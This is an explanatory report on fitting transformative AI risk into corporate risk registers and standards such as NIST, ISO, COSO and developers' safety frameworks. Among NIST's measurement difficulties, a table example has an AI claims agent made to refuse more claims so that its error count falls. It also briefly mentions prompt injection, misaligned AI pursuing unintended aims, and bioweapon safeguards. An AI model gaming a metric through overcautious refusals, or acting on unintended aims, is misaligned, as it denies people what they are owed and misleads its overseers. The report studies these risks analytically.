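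AI progress on benchmarks has been faster than forecasters expected, which is some reason to think their estimates of catastrophe are too low as well. Among LEAP's experts, the median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2030 rises from 0.08% if progress is slow to 1% if it is rapid. But faster progress on benchmarks has not yet brought large changes in employment or economic output, and Todd notes that he and most other forecasters got that right. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-range risks than other participants. So a company can't use forecasters' track records to decide whose views on catastrophe to trust.

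A company may soon be able to ask an AI system for the probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and says the next task is to learn how this success declines on less ordinary ones. The four AI models in the table already disagree, putting the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 anywhere from 1.5% to 7.5%. The record of human crowds also gives reason for caution. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasting questions and contracts. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds expected, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

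## What happens to a risk score when the loss is larger than the company?

Even if everyone agrees on a probability, the score doesn't distinguish between losses in the top impact box. Suppose a company's top box is "over $100 million", and everyone accepts a 2% yearly chance for each of two risks. One is a factory fire that would do $120 million of damage. The other is a failure of widely used AI systems that would do $50 billion of damage across the economy. Both get the same score, although the expected yearly loss is $2.4 million for the fire and $1 billion for the AI failure, more than 400 times as much.

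### How a matrix can reverse the order

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this "range compression". It happens in every box. On the retailer's scale, an impact of 3 covers losses from $500,000 to $2 million, so two risks with that rating can differ in cost by a factor of four at most, but the top box has no upper limit. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

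A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Here are two that the retailer might score.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and fairly common | 6% | $550,000 | 3 × 3 | 9 | $33,000 |
| Large and rare | 4% | $9 million | 2 × 4 | 8 | $360,000 |

The large risk has the lower score, although its expected loss is about eleven times as big.

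Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when common risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a two-by-two grid measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, with the cells divided at 0.5, and the likelihood and severity of each risk add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 falls in a medium cell, and likelihood times severity is 0.035. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 falls in the low cell, and the product is 0.14. Every risk in the low cell is larger than every risk in the medium cells, so a company would do better to rank them at random.

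In many real lists of risks, the more severe risks tend to be less likely, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out, and AI risks may be starting to follow this pattern. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that recorded AI incidents fell by about 80% relative to usage between 2023 and 2025. Over a similar period, the worst incidents became more severe. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. Trout and colleagues admit that the incident data are noisy, and several of them work in insurance and have a financial interest in selling more of it. But if they are right, the likelihood rating for an AI failure should be falling while the impact rating rises, and a score that multiplies the two might hardly change.

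### Sorting and measuring

Defenders of the matrix reply that nobody meant it to measure anything. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the format because it quickly shows senior managers the most significant issues, so they can concentrate on those. A factory fire and an economy-wide AI failure both deserve a senior manager's attention, and the matrix separates these risks from minor ones. Others say that a matrix is the only option when numbers are scarce. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, rejects this argument because the ratings people use instead have all the usual weaknesses of subjective judgement.

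Few experiments have tested how well people understand risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 people answered questions about imaginary flood risks. Some saw a matrix and others read a short paragraph with the same information, and those who saw the matrix did not always do better. People did better when the labels on the axes grew as fast as the risks, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The experiments tested whether members of the public understood the information, not whether companies that use a matrix make better decisions.

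The defence works for sorting risks but fails when a company uses the scores to divide up a budget, because a score of 10 might stand for $2.4 million or $1 billion. A company could fix much of this with better labels and extra loss categories, perhaps one for $1 billion to $10 billion and another for anything larger. But it is not obvious what a company worth $300 million should put in those categories.

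### The solvency cap

A company worth $300 million can lose at most $300 million, even if a court holds it responsible for a $50 billion loss. The company would go bankrupt, and limited liability means its shareholders wouldn't owe the rest. For the company, a 2% chance of a $50 billion loss is therefore a 2% chance of losing $300 million, which is an expected loss of $6 million. The full expected loss is $1 billion, and the company's risk register leaves out the other $994 million, which falls on customers, lenders, taxpayers and strangers.

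Losses of $300 million and $50 billion would both bankrupt the company, so from the shareholders' point of view it makes sense to give both the highest rating. But the larger loss would be much worse for everyone else.

The cap also changes which precautions are worth buying for the company. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would halve the chance of the $50 billion failure, from 2% to 1%. It would save society $500 million in expected losses but save the company only $3 million, so a company that cared only about its own money would not buy it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this idea, from the economist Steven Shavell, to young companies that sell legal help from AI. They can serve thousands of users cheaply, but a systematic error could harm many users at once, and the damages might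 be many times what the company owns.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which frontier AI developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, about the most commercial insurance that Trout thinks any company can buy. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, while smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the outcome would have depended on whether their investors panicked. These assessments can go out of date quickly. For example, Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion but noted that it was growing aggressively. A developer with more money can cover a larger loss, but a bad enough accident would exceed any developer's assets.

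Trout expected the cap to be the industry's main distortion and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. The theory assumes that a company cares only about the money it has now, but the heads of AI companies also care about future profits and about winning a race they think is historic. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout presents this as a gut feeling, but if it is right, a developer could fully count the harm to others in its risk register and still take too little care.

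The developer's cap is also a risk for companies that use its AI. The insurer with the claims agent may have a contract that makes the developer pay for faulty decisions. But if one fault hits thousands of customers in the same week, they will all claim against the developer, and each will get a share of whatever is left. The insurer's own cover may not help either. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and to limit the payment for any single claim. If the insurer counts the contract and the insurance policy as controls, its residual score will be too low for the events in the top box.

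The landlord mostly suffers harm from AI rather than causing it. It owes nobody compensation for what AI does, so it can lose no more than the value of the business, and its lenders absorb any further loss. If its tenants close because of somebody else's AI, it will probably have nobody to sue.

One remedy is to give each risk two impact ratings, one for the loss to the company and one for the harm to everybody else. The second would be close to zero for the landlord and could be enormous for a developer. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They consider ISO 31000 less relevant to modelling the risks of advanced AI because it deals mainly with risks to an organisation, while advanced AI also endangers society. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues measured harm to the world, so its 21.5% chance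 of catastrophe belongs with the second rating and does not measure the landlord's financial loss.

### When the tail decides the average

Whoever fills in that second rating has to estimate the average harm, which can depend almost entirely on the worst cases. This can happen when losses have a fat tail, meaning that the largest can be thousands of times the typical loss and that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

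The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the smallest possible loss and a controls how quickly large losses become rare. If a is above 1, the average loss is m × a/(a − 1). With a smallest loss of $1 million, the average is $2 million when a is 2 and $11 million when a is 1.1. When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

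Capping the loss makes the average finite again, but the average then depends on the cap. With a equal to 1 and losses capped at $300 million, the average is $6.7 million. With a cap of $50 billion, it is $11.8 million, and every further tenfold increase in the cap adds another $2.3 million. The company's expected loss is finite only because the company leaves out losses beyond the point where it goes bankrupt.

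Nobody knows whether losses from AI follow a fat-tailed distribution. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) presents a toy model in which the loss is zero until an AI system crosses a critical point, after which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The fat tail comes from the model's assumptions, not from data on AI.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that not knowing how widely losses vary is enough to produce a fat tail. Suppose losses follow a bell curve with a known average. If an analyst knows the spread (standard deviation), the chance of a loss five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from only four observations, the chance of a loss five estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 270,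 because the true spread may be much wider than those four suggest. More observations make the tail thinner, but it stays fatter than a bell curve's for any finite number of them.

Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that a lost dollar hurts more the poorer people are. In his model, the hurt grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value of having a little more to live on in the future becomes infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up almost everything today to soften a catastrophe that will very probably never come. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". It concerns human welfare, so it does not mean that a company's expected loss in dollars is infinite.

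Weitzman removed the infinity, which he didn't take literally, by setting a minimum level of consumption. The result is finite but depends heavily on that minimum. He sets it at 1% of current consumption in one example and 0.1% in another, depending on how much society would pay to avoid its own end, and few people have a considered opinion about which is right.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If they held, humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit. He also looked in economic history for tails as fat as the theorem requires. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, ten-year falls in output per person had a Pareto exponent (the a in the formula above) of about 4.2, or 2.4 for the very worst falls. Even with an exponent of 3, the theorem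 would hold only if people were more averse to risk than they normally seem to be.

The asteroid objection works as well for AI as for the climate. The historical data are less reassuring for AI, since all those countries' disasters happened in a world without transformative AI. Nordhaus still thought extreme events deserve careful attention, and mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one of them.

Nordhaus describes a test that a company could use. A planner decides how far from a fault line to allow buildings, first ignoring any earthquake with a yearly chance below 1%, then any below 0.1%, then any below 0.01%. If the distance stops changing, the planner can ignore even rarer earthquakes. The landlord could test the size of its cash reserve in the same way. It would probably find that the reserve stops changing fairly soon, because no reserve it could afford would save it from losses above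 a certain size.

### One cause, several entries

Weitzman allowed an exception to the theorem for dangers that threaten only a small part of a portfolio. An investor with shares in 500 companies can absorb the bankruptcy of one. The exception fails if the same event hits all 500, and something similar can happen within a single risk register.

Suppose a company with $100 million in capital lists four risks: a cyberattack, the loss of key staff, a fall in demand and the failure of a supplier. Each has a 10% yearly chance of costing $30 million. The company can survive any three of them in one year, but not all four.

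| | If the four are independent | If one cause produces all four |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each entry | The same | The same |
| Expected loss in a year | $12 million | $12 million |
| Chance of bankruptcy in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

Expected losses add up correctly whether or not the risks are connected. But if the risks are connected, separate scores understate the chance of losing everything at once, which a company with limited capital should care about most. The total expected loss may also be too low if one loss makes another worse, as when a company has to recover from a cyberattack after its best engineers have left.

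Transformative AI could plausibly affect all four. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. A fault at one of these companies, or a new model that is better at hacking, could therefore change several entries at once. A single court ruling could also make many companies liable for things their AI agents have already done. Some connections are helpful, though. The same AI that makes cyberattacks more common may also make the engineers easier to replace.

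Adding a fifth entry called "transformative AI", with a 10% chance of losing $120 million, would double the register's expected loss to $24 million if the other four entries stayed as they are, although the company would be in no more danger than before. A better fifth entry would contain only the extra loss when the other four coincide, such as the cost of a bank calling in its loan. The company would also mark the four as having a common cause. Companies would have to work out these connections largely for themselves, since Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave them out.

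### The missing gains

A loss-only scale also leaves out the gains that make companies want AI. Trout and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years. For the insurer, AI might reduce premium income by $40 million a year but also reduce the cost of handling claims by $30 million, for a net loss of $10 million. A register that lists only the lost premiums overstates that loss fourfold. The insurer could record both effects under ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and allows that effect to be positive. According to Touzet and colleagues, many experts dislike that definition and prefer to use "risk" only for harm.

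Comparing gains with catastrophes is harder. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the largest risk of immediate human extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth. In one example, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and the planner would accept a risk of no more than 0.0028%, or about 1 in 36,000. A less risk-averse planner would accept a far higher risk. People who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about whether to build the technology. A company that nets the gains against the losses also has to decide how risk-averse to be.

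The company also has a more practical reason not to net possible gains against possible losses. Suppose a company worth $300 million has a 50% chance of gaining $400 million from AI and a 10% chance of going bankrupt because of it. On average it gains $170 million, but if it goes bankrupt, it can't pay its creditors with the profits it would have made if things had gone better. The board therefore needs to see the possible gain and the risk of bankruptcy separately.

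### Does it belong in the register at all?

A risk manager could reasonably say that none of this belongs in a company's risk register, because every entry needs an owner and a response, and the landlord can't make a catastrophe less likely. On this view, the landlord has no more reason to list transformative AI than to list asteroids. Nordhaus similarly argues that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes are irrelevant to the choice of policy, even if they dominate the expected loss.

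This is a good argument for leaving out human extinction, but it is much weaker for disasters the company might survive, because how well it survives depends partly on its own decisions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. Trout and colleagues describe how major building projects halted and airliners stayed on the ground because bank loans required insurance that nobody could buy. Although builders could not have prevented the attacks, they could have checked their loan agreements beforehand to see what would happen if the insurance disappeared.

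A company can ask the same sort of question about AI. The insurer can find out whether its claims agent would run on another developer's model, whether enough staff still know how to settle claims by hand, and how much of its protection depends on outside money. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover some AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none above that, where governments would have to step in. A company that relies on insurance for the largest events may need bigger reserves instead.

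The landlord could write in its risk register that a third of its tenants leave within two years, its bank refuses to renew its loans and nobody wants to buy an empty office building. That would be a better entry than "AI catastrophe". The finance chief would own it, and the response would be to limit debt and plan how to convert two of the buildings into flats. Both measures would also help in an ordinary recession, so the landlord can justify part of the cost without any forecast about AI.

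## What do the existing risk management standards say about transformative AI?

The landlord wrote its entry without help from any standard. Most risk managers would look for one first, since it would give them a ready-made procedure that they could cite if something went wrong. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) notes that insurers and courts may expect a company to have made reasonable use of recognised guidance, even if it is voluntary. Several standards now cover AI, but they help far more with organising the work than with filling in the likelihood column.

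### NIST's framework

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. "Map" means finding out what an AI system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and rating the system. "Manage" means deciding which risks to reduce, avoid or accept. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities that support the other three. The insurer with the claims agent would list the ways the agent could harm customers, count its errors, cap its payments and name the person who can switch it off.

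A company that follows the framework ends up with a documented process. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences, and one item under Map calls for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. It suggests evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The insurer can find all of these for a claims agent, but they help little with an event that has never happened. NIST also supplies no scale or formula, so two companies can follow the framework faithfully and produce scores that nobody can compare.

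NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, gives seven reasons why AI risk is hard to measure, and these might apply to the claims agent.

| Difficulty | What it could mean for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Third-party software, hardware and data | The developer measures risk in its own way and may not explain how |
| Emergent risks | The agent develops a fault that nobody was tracking |
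| Lack of reliable metrics | Staff reduce the count of wrong payments by making the agent refuse more claims |
| Stage of the system's life | A test before launch gives a different result from a test a year later |
| Real-world settings | Customers send in stranger claims than the testers imagined |
| Inscrutability | Nobody can explain why the agent paid a particular claim |
| Human baseline | The insurer never counted how often its own staff made the same mistakes |

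The seven risk measurement challenges in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework all concern measuring an AI system, and none covers how insurance prices change when every insurer has one. NIST includes harm to the global financial system among its examples of possible harms, so very large losses are within the framework's scope, but it gives no method for estimating them. Barrett and colleagues credit NIST with prompting companies to think about society as a whole. They also observe that it had treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance.

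NIST also warns that a company's inability to measure an AI risk does not mean that the risk is either high or low. Risk registers represent this badly. If a company sorts its register by score, an entry with no score drops to the bottom, and if somebody enters a 3 to avoid a blank, it looks like a considered judgement of "medium". One item under Measure asks organisations to consider ways of tracking risks that they cannot yet assess, which at least keeps such an entry from being forgotten.

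### Who decides how much risk is too much?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not set a risk tolerance. NIST reasons that the acceptable level depends on the use, the law and the organisation's priorities, and will change as AI does. It advises companies to follow their sector's rules if there are any, and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance of their own.

NIST probably had little choice but to let organizations set their own risk tolerances, since its document is meant for hospitals, banks and film studios alike. This works for ordinary uses of AI. If the insurer tolerates too many wrong refusals, its customers can complain or leave, and its regulator can intervene. But a developer whose model could do $50 billion of damage would be setting a tolerance for losses that fall mostly on other people, and the solvency cap gives it a reason to set that tolerance too high. NIST concedes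 that frameworks like its own may be of little use in some settings until people work out how to specify tolerances for AI.

NIST gives firmer advice about catastrophe. Where "catastrophic risks are present", it advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risks sufficiently. This is clear enough for a chemical plant whose AI controller has begun to open the wrong valves. For frontier AI, the advice depends on what "present" means, and NIST attaches no probability to it. If a 10% chance within five years is enough, the expert estimates in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues already give grounds for stopping, although they concern AI in general and not any one system. If the danger has to be specific and close, hardly any developer would stop. The same passage mentions harms that are imminent or already occurring, which favours the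 narrower reading. On that reading, the advice might come too late for a system that does its damage quickly.

### A revision with a new name

NIST is now revising the framework. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, traces the revision to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The Delphi experts ranked false information among their five most severe risks, so a company that takes its list of AI risks from the revised framework may want to check the list against another source.

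The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST has been updating its wording to comply. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment. The draft updates the 2023 framework and keeps its four functions. Its title could mislead a board member into thinking that the US government has published a method for managing AI that far surpasses human beings, which is what specialists normally mean by "superintelligence" (SI). Version 1.0 remains the latest finished version until NIST completes the revision. A company that relies on version 1.0's advice about catastrophic risks should check whether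 the revision keeps it.

NIST is also adding to the framework. In August 2026 it published a draft method for evaluating AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which may eventually help with some of the seven difficulties. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a supplement for critical infrastructure, which is meant to cover fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", meaning that a system under stress loses some functions instead of collapsing. An operator can justify measures like these without knowing the probability of a failure, because they limit the harm from many kinds of failure.

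A separate NIST draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), explains how registers of technology risks should feed the enterprise risk profile, and so reach the board. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among these technologies, alongside privacy, supply chains and internet-connected devices, and says the aim is to express their risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks. This process suits the claims agent but not the landlord's empty offices, because the landlord has no AI system to put in a technology register. The landlord's risk is a fall in demand, which would reach the board through the finance or property department, if at all.

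### Two ISO standards

ISO, the international standards body, has published two relevant standards with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. ISO/IEC 23894, from February 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk and, like NIST's, describes a process. It follows the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 almost clause by clause and adds material about AI, including a list of objectives that AI might affect (such as fairness, safety and privacy) and a list of sources of risk (such as a high level of automation or poor training data).

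The guidance does help with the impact column, because it tells organisations to distinguish the consequences for the business from those for individuals and society. A developer that did this would have the two impact ratings that the solvency cap makes necessary, but it would still need a scale for rating the consequences for individuals and society.

ISO 31000, the underlying standard, covers extreme events only briefly. It says that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, that this matters when the consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques usually gives more insight than one. It does not say what to do when the techniques disagree by a factor of a hundred, as forecasts of AI catastrophe have.

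An outside auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. To meet the standard, the company must set up a management system for AI, with a policy, objectives, internal audits and a repeatable way to assess risk. It must also separately assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives further guidance on doing so. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, and the company must state which it applies and justify leaving out the others.

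Risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 includes consequences, likelihood and the resulting level of risk, but the standard asks for a realistic likelihood only "where applicable". A company that doesn't want to invent a likelihood for a severe AI scenario could therefore leave it blank and still conform. A certificate is also weak evidence of how much risk a company carries, since the auditor checks whether the company has a suitable process and follows it. A frontier developer and a shop with a customer-service chatbot can both earn one.

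### COSO and the office copilot

The most detailed of these documents is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026. It covers AI that produces content such as text, images and code, and it builds on COSO's 2013 framework for internal control, the set of checks that keeps a company's operations, financial reports and legal compliance reliable. That framework has five components and 17 principles and is separate from COSO's ERM framework.

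COSO sorts the uses of generative AI into eight types, from extracting data to helping people write. A company first sets up a committee to oversee AI, then makes an inventory of every use, including "shadow AI" that staff have adopted without permission. It assesses the risks of each use, designs and implements controls, and monitors the results. The assessment should consider scenarios that combine likelihood and impact. Staff should also ask "what if" questions to find hidden dependencies, and update the risk register whenever a model or its configuration changes, without waiting for the annual review.

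One of COSO's examples of automated processing is insurance claims, so the insurer can apply the guidance almost directly. It would adapt the controls COSO suggests for automatic postings, letting the agent pay a claim by itself only if the agent's confidence exceeded a tested threshold and sending the rest to a person. Several people would have to approve any change to the threshold, and nobody who could change it would also review the results. The insurer would track how often staff reversed the agent's decisions. A rising reversal rate would be a good key risk indicator, and after a few months the insurer would have real data for its residual score.

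The losses in COSO's own cases are of the same kind. In one, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, an AI accounting tool did not detect the change, and the company's accounts for the month left out an expense. Staff found the error at the end of the month and had to make an adjustment the next month. COSO wants companies to look for risks that include hallucination (plausible but false output), drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), bias, dependence on vendors and prompt injection (instructions to the AI hidden in the material it reads).

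COSO's guidance contains no scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe or transforms an economy. Social and environmental impacts appear in a diagram of AI governance, but COSO doesn't develop them. The guidance also leaves out AI's effects on the economy, covering only the reverse, with an example of a sales forecasting model that may need retraining if economic conditions shift. The text has no rating scale, although the summary offers risk assessment matrices among its starter templates.

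The guidance can't fairly be faulted for this, because it is about internal control, and a company's strategy belongs elsewhere. COSO presents it as an extension of an earlier paper on AI and ERM. The danger is that companies could use it in a way that misleads their boards. If the landlord followed the roadmap, it would list two people using a chatbot to draft letters in its inventory and assess the risk of a badly drafted letter. Its risk register would then contain an entry called "AI", with an owner, controls and a comfortable score, and the board might think the subject was closed.

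### The Berkeley guidance

Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most direct attempt to bring catastrophes into this kind of framework. They wrote their guidance while NIST was still drafting its framework, and last revised the guidance in February 2023. NIST had said it wanted to address unlikely events with very serious consequences but needed practical advice, so the Berkeley group tried to supply advice that companies could fit into their existing ERM.

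They say that a company choosing scenarios should not consider only the most likely ones, or ignore one because nobody can yet measure its probability or size. They suggest tracking such risks in the risk register anyway. They add that this is in the company's own interest, because great harm to society can lead to lost sales, a ruined reputation or legal liability for the company. This argument is persuasive for harms up to the size that would bankrupt the company, but much less so for larger ones.

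For impact, Barrett and colleagues adapted a scale that NIST already used for cybersecurity. A "moderate" event does significant damage but kills nobody. A "high" event has a severe or catastrophic effect on the organisation, individuals or society as a whole, and a "very high" event has several such effects. They added a list of warning signs that an AI system might belong near the top of the scale. These include failures that could hit many critical services at once, small harms that add up across a population, badly specified goals, and AI that helps improve AI.

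The list would help a company notice a large risk, but the scale would not show how large it is. Under these definitions, an accident that kills one worker and an AI failure that shuts down a country's hospitals could both be rated "high". The scale still has Cox's range compression, even though its designers altered it specifically to accommodate catastrophes.

Barrett and colleagues are more helpful about time. They recommend that a company reassess at least once a year and ask whether its answers would change over a longer period, as the retailer's likelihood rating did when the horizon went from one year to ten. They also recommend that the register list events that would trigger a reassessment, such as finding that a control doesn't work or much more powerful AI arriving sooner than expected. Forecasters have underestimated AI so badly since 2022 that a company that adopted the second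 trigger then would have had to reassess several times by now.

The group accepted that many of these risks had no usable numbers, and aimed for steps that an auditor could at least check. An auditor can confirm that a company considered an extreme scenario, wrote it down and named a trigger, but will find it much harder to judge whether the company thought about the scenario sensibly.

Berkeley researchers followed this work with a longer profile for general-purpose AI in November 2023, which they updated in January 2025. It advises developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to check them before deciding whether to go ahead with a model. That goes some way towards filling the gap NIST left on tolerance, but mainly for companies that build AI. (Developers' own safety frameworks and the new AI laws also set thresholds.)

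### From single uses to the whole company

ISACA, an association for people who audit and govern information technology, has tried to broaden risk assessment in a different way. Carmichael's *Six Steps to Integrate AI Risk into Enterprise Risk Management* recommends finding out where a company uses AI and what could fail, then looking at what the systems have in common. The insurer might use AI to settle claims, detect fraud and answer customers' questions. If all three systems run on one developer's model, three moderate entries in the register could hide one serious exposure.

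Carmichael would describe this exposure as a business scenario and link it to risks already on the enterprise register, such as the failure of a critical service. This handles the common-cause problem better than scoring each system separately, and it doesn't require a new "AI risk" category. But the search starts with the company's own AI, so it would find the insurer's dependence on one developer and miss the possibility that a competitor's AI halves the price of insurance.

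Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. *Managing the risks of generative AI*, a paper in the Journal of Operational Risk, reviews 76 articles, identifies 36 risks of ten types, and maps them onto Basel II's four categories. The risks include hallucinations, loss of control and concerns about customers' well-being. The paper also links them to six business functions, from strategy to legal compliance, as a starting point for scenario modelling.

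A bank can use this classification to decide which department should be responsible for an AI risk and which records of past losses might be relevant, but it does not tell the bank how large a loss to expect. Basel II also excludes strategic risk from its definition of operational risk, so a collapse in the price of a bank's services would not count, whatever caused it. The paper concludes that the risks of generative AI are both strategic and operational, so the four categories do not cover all of them.

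Under Basel II's most advanced approach, some banks did quantify their operational risk, using their own models to calculate how much capital would cover their operational losses in all but one year in a thousand. Although these banks had years of loss data, their methods varied so much that their results were hard to compare, which is partly why regulators later replaced the models with a standard formula.

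The table compares what each document covers and produces.

| Standard or guidance | Unit of analysis | Output | Catastrophic or economy-wide change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework, version 1.0 | An AI system and its context | A documented process, with no set scale or tolerance | Stop where catastrophic risks are present; no probability given and no method for economic effects |
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Any objective of the organisation | A process | Combine techniques when severe events are hard to quantify |
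| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | The organisation's AI activities | A process, with lists of objectives and causes of risk | Separate assessment of consequences for society; no scale |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | The organisation's management system for AI | A certifiable system and a statement of controls | Assessment of effects on society; no required threshold |
| COSO's generative AI guidance | Each use of generative AI | Controls, indicators and a living risk register | No such scenario |
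| Barrett and colleagues | An AI system, project or enterprise | Impact levels, warning signs and triggers | Covers catastrophes, including those with no measurable probability; one level spans very different losses |
| Carmichael | AI uses across the enterprise | Business scenarios linked to existing risks | Covers failures of shared providers; starts from the company's own AI |
| *Managing the risks of generative AI* | Business functions | A classification of 36 risks | Recognises strategic risks, which fall outside Basel II's operational categories |

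## Can a company reuse the risk levels set by AI developers and regulators?

The insurer's risk manager has read the standards but still has no scale for rating a severe AI failure. The developer of the model behind the claims agent publishes risk ratings, and reusing one would save a lot of work. Suppose the developer is Anthropic. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and kept its rating for misalignment risk (the risk of catastrophic harm from an AI system that pursues aims nobody intended) at "low". The insurer's risk register also has a "low" level, which is colored green.

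Copying the word would be a mistake, because Anthropic was answering a different question from the insurer's. The way developers set their levels helps explain the difference.

### From a test to a level

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar safety frameworks for the most severe risks. The developer tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. If it has, the developer applies those safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

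The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of doing severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create entirely new ways of doing severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

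The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for areas such as cyberattacks and manipulation. The company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a written argument that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was originally more mechanical. It matched capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The policy still has thresholds, but Anthropic now also publishes regular Risk Reports that present its argument for how much risk all its models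 pose together.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, contains a good example of the whole process. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that comes with a new model. The CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic compared the model's results on three kinds of automated test with levels chosen in advance.

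| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 |

The results were mixed, and Anthropic doubted whether the DNA test reliably predicted what would work in a laboratory. It decided the model might have crossed the threshold and treated it as if it had. The safeguards include filters that check requests as they arrive, limits on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic judged the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible".

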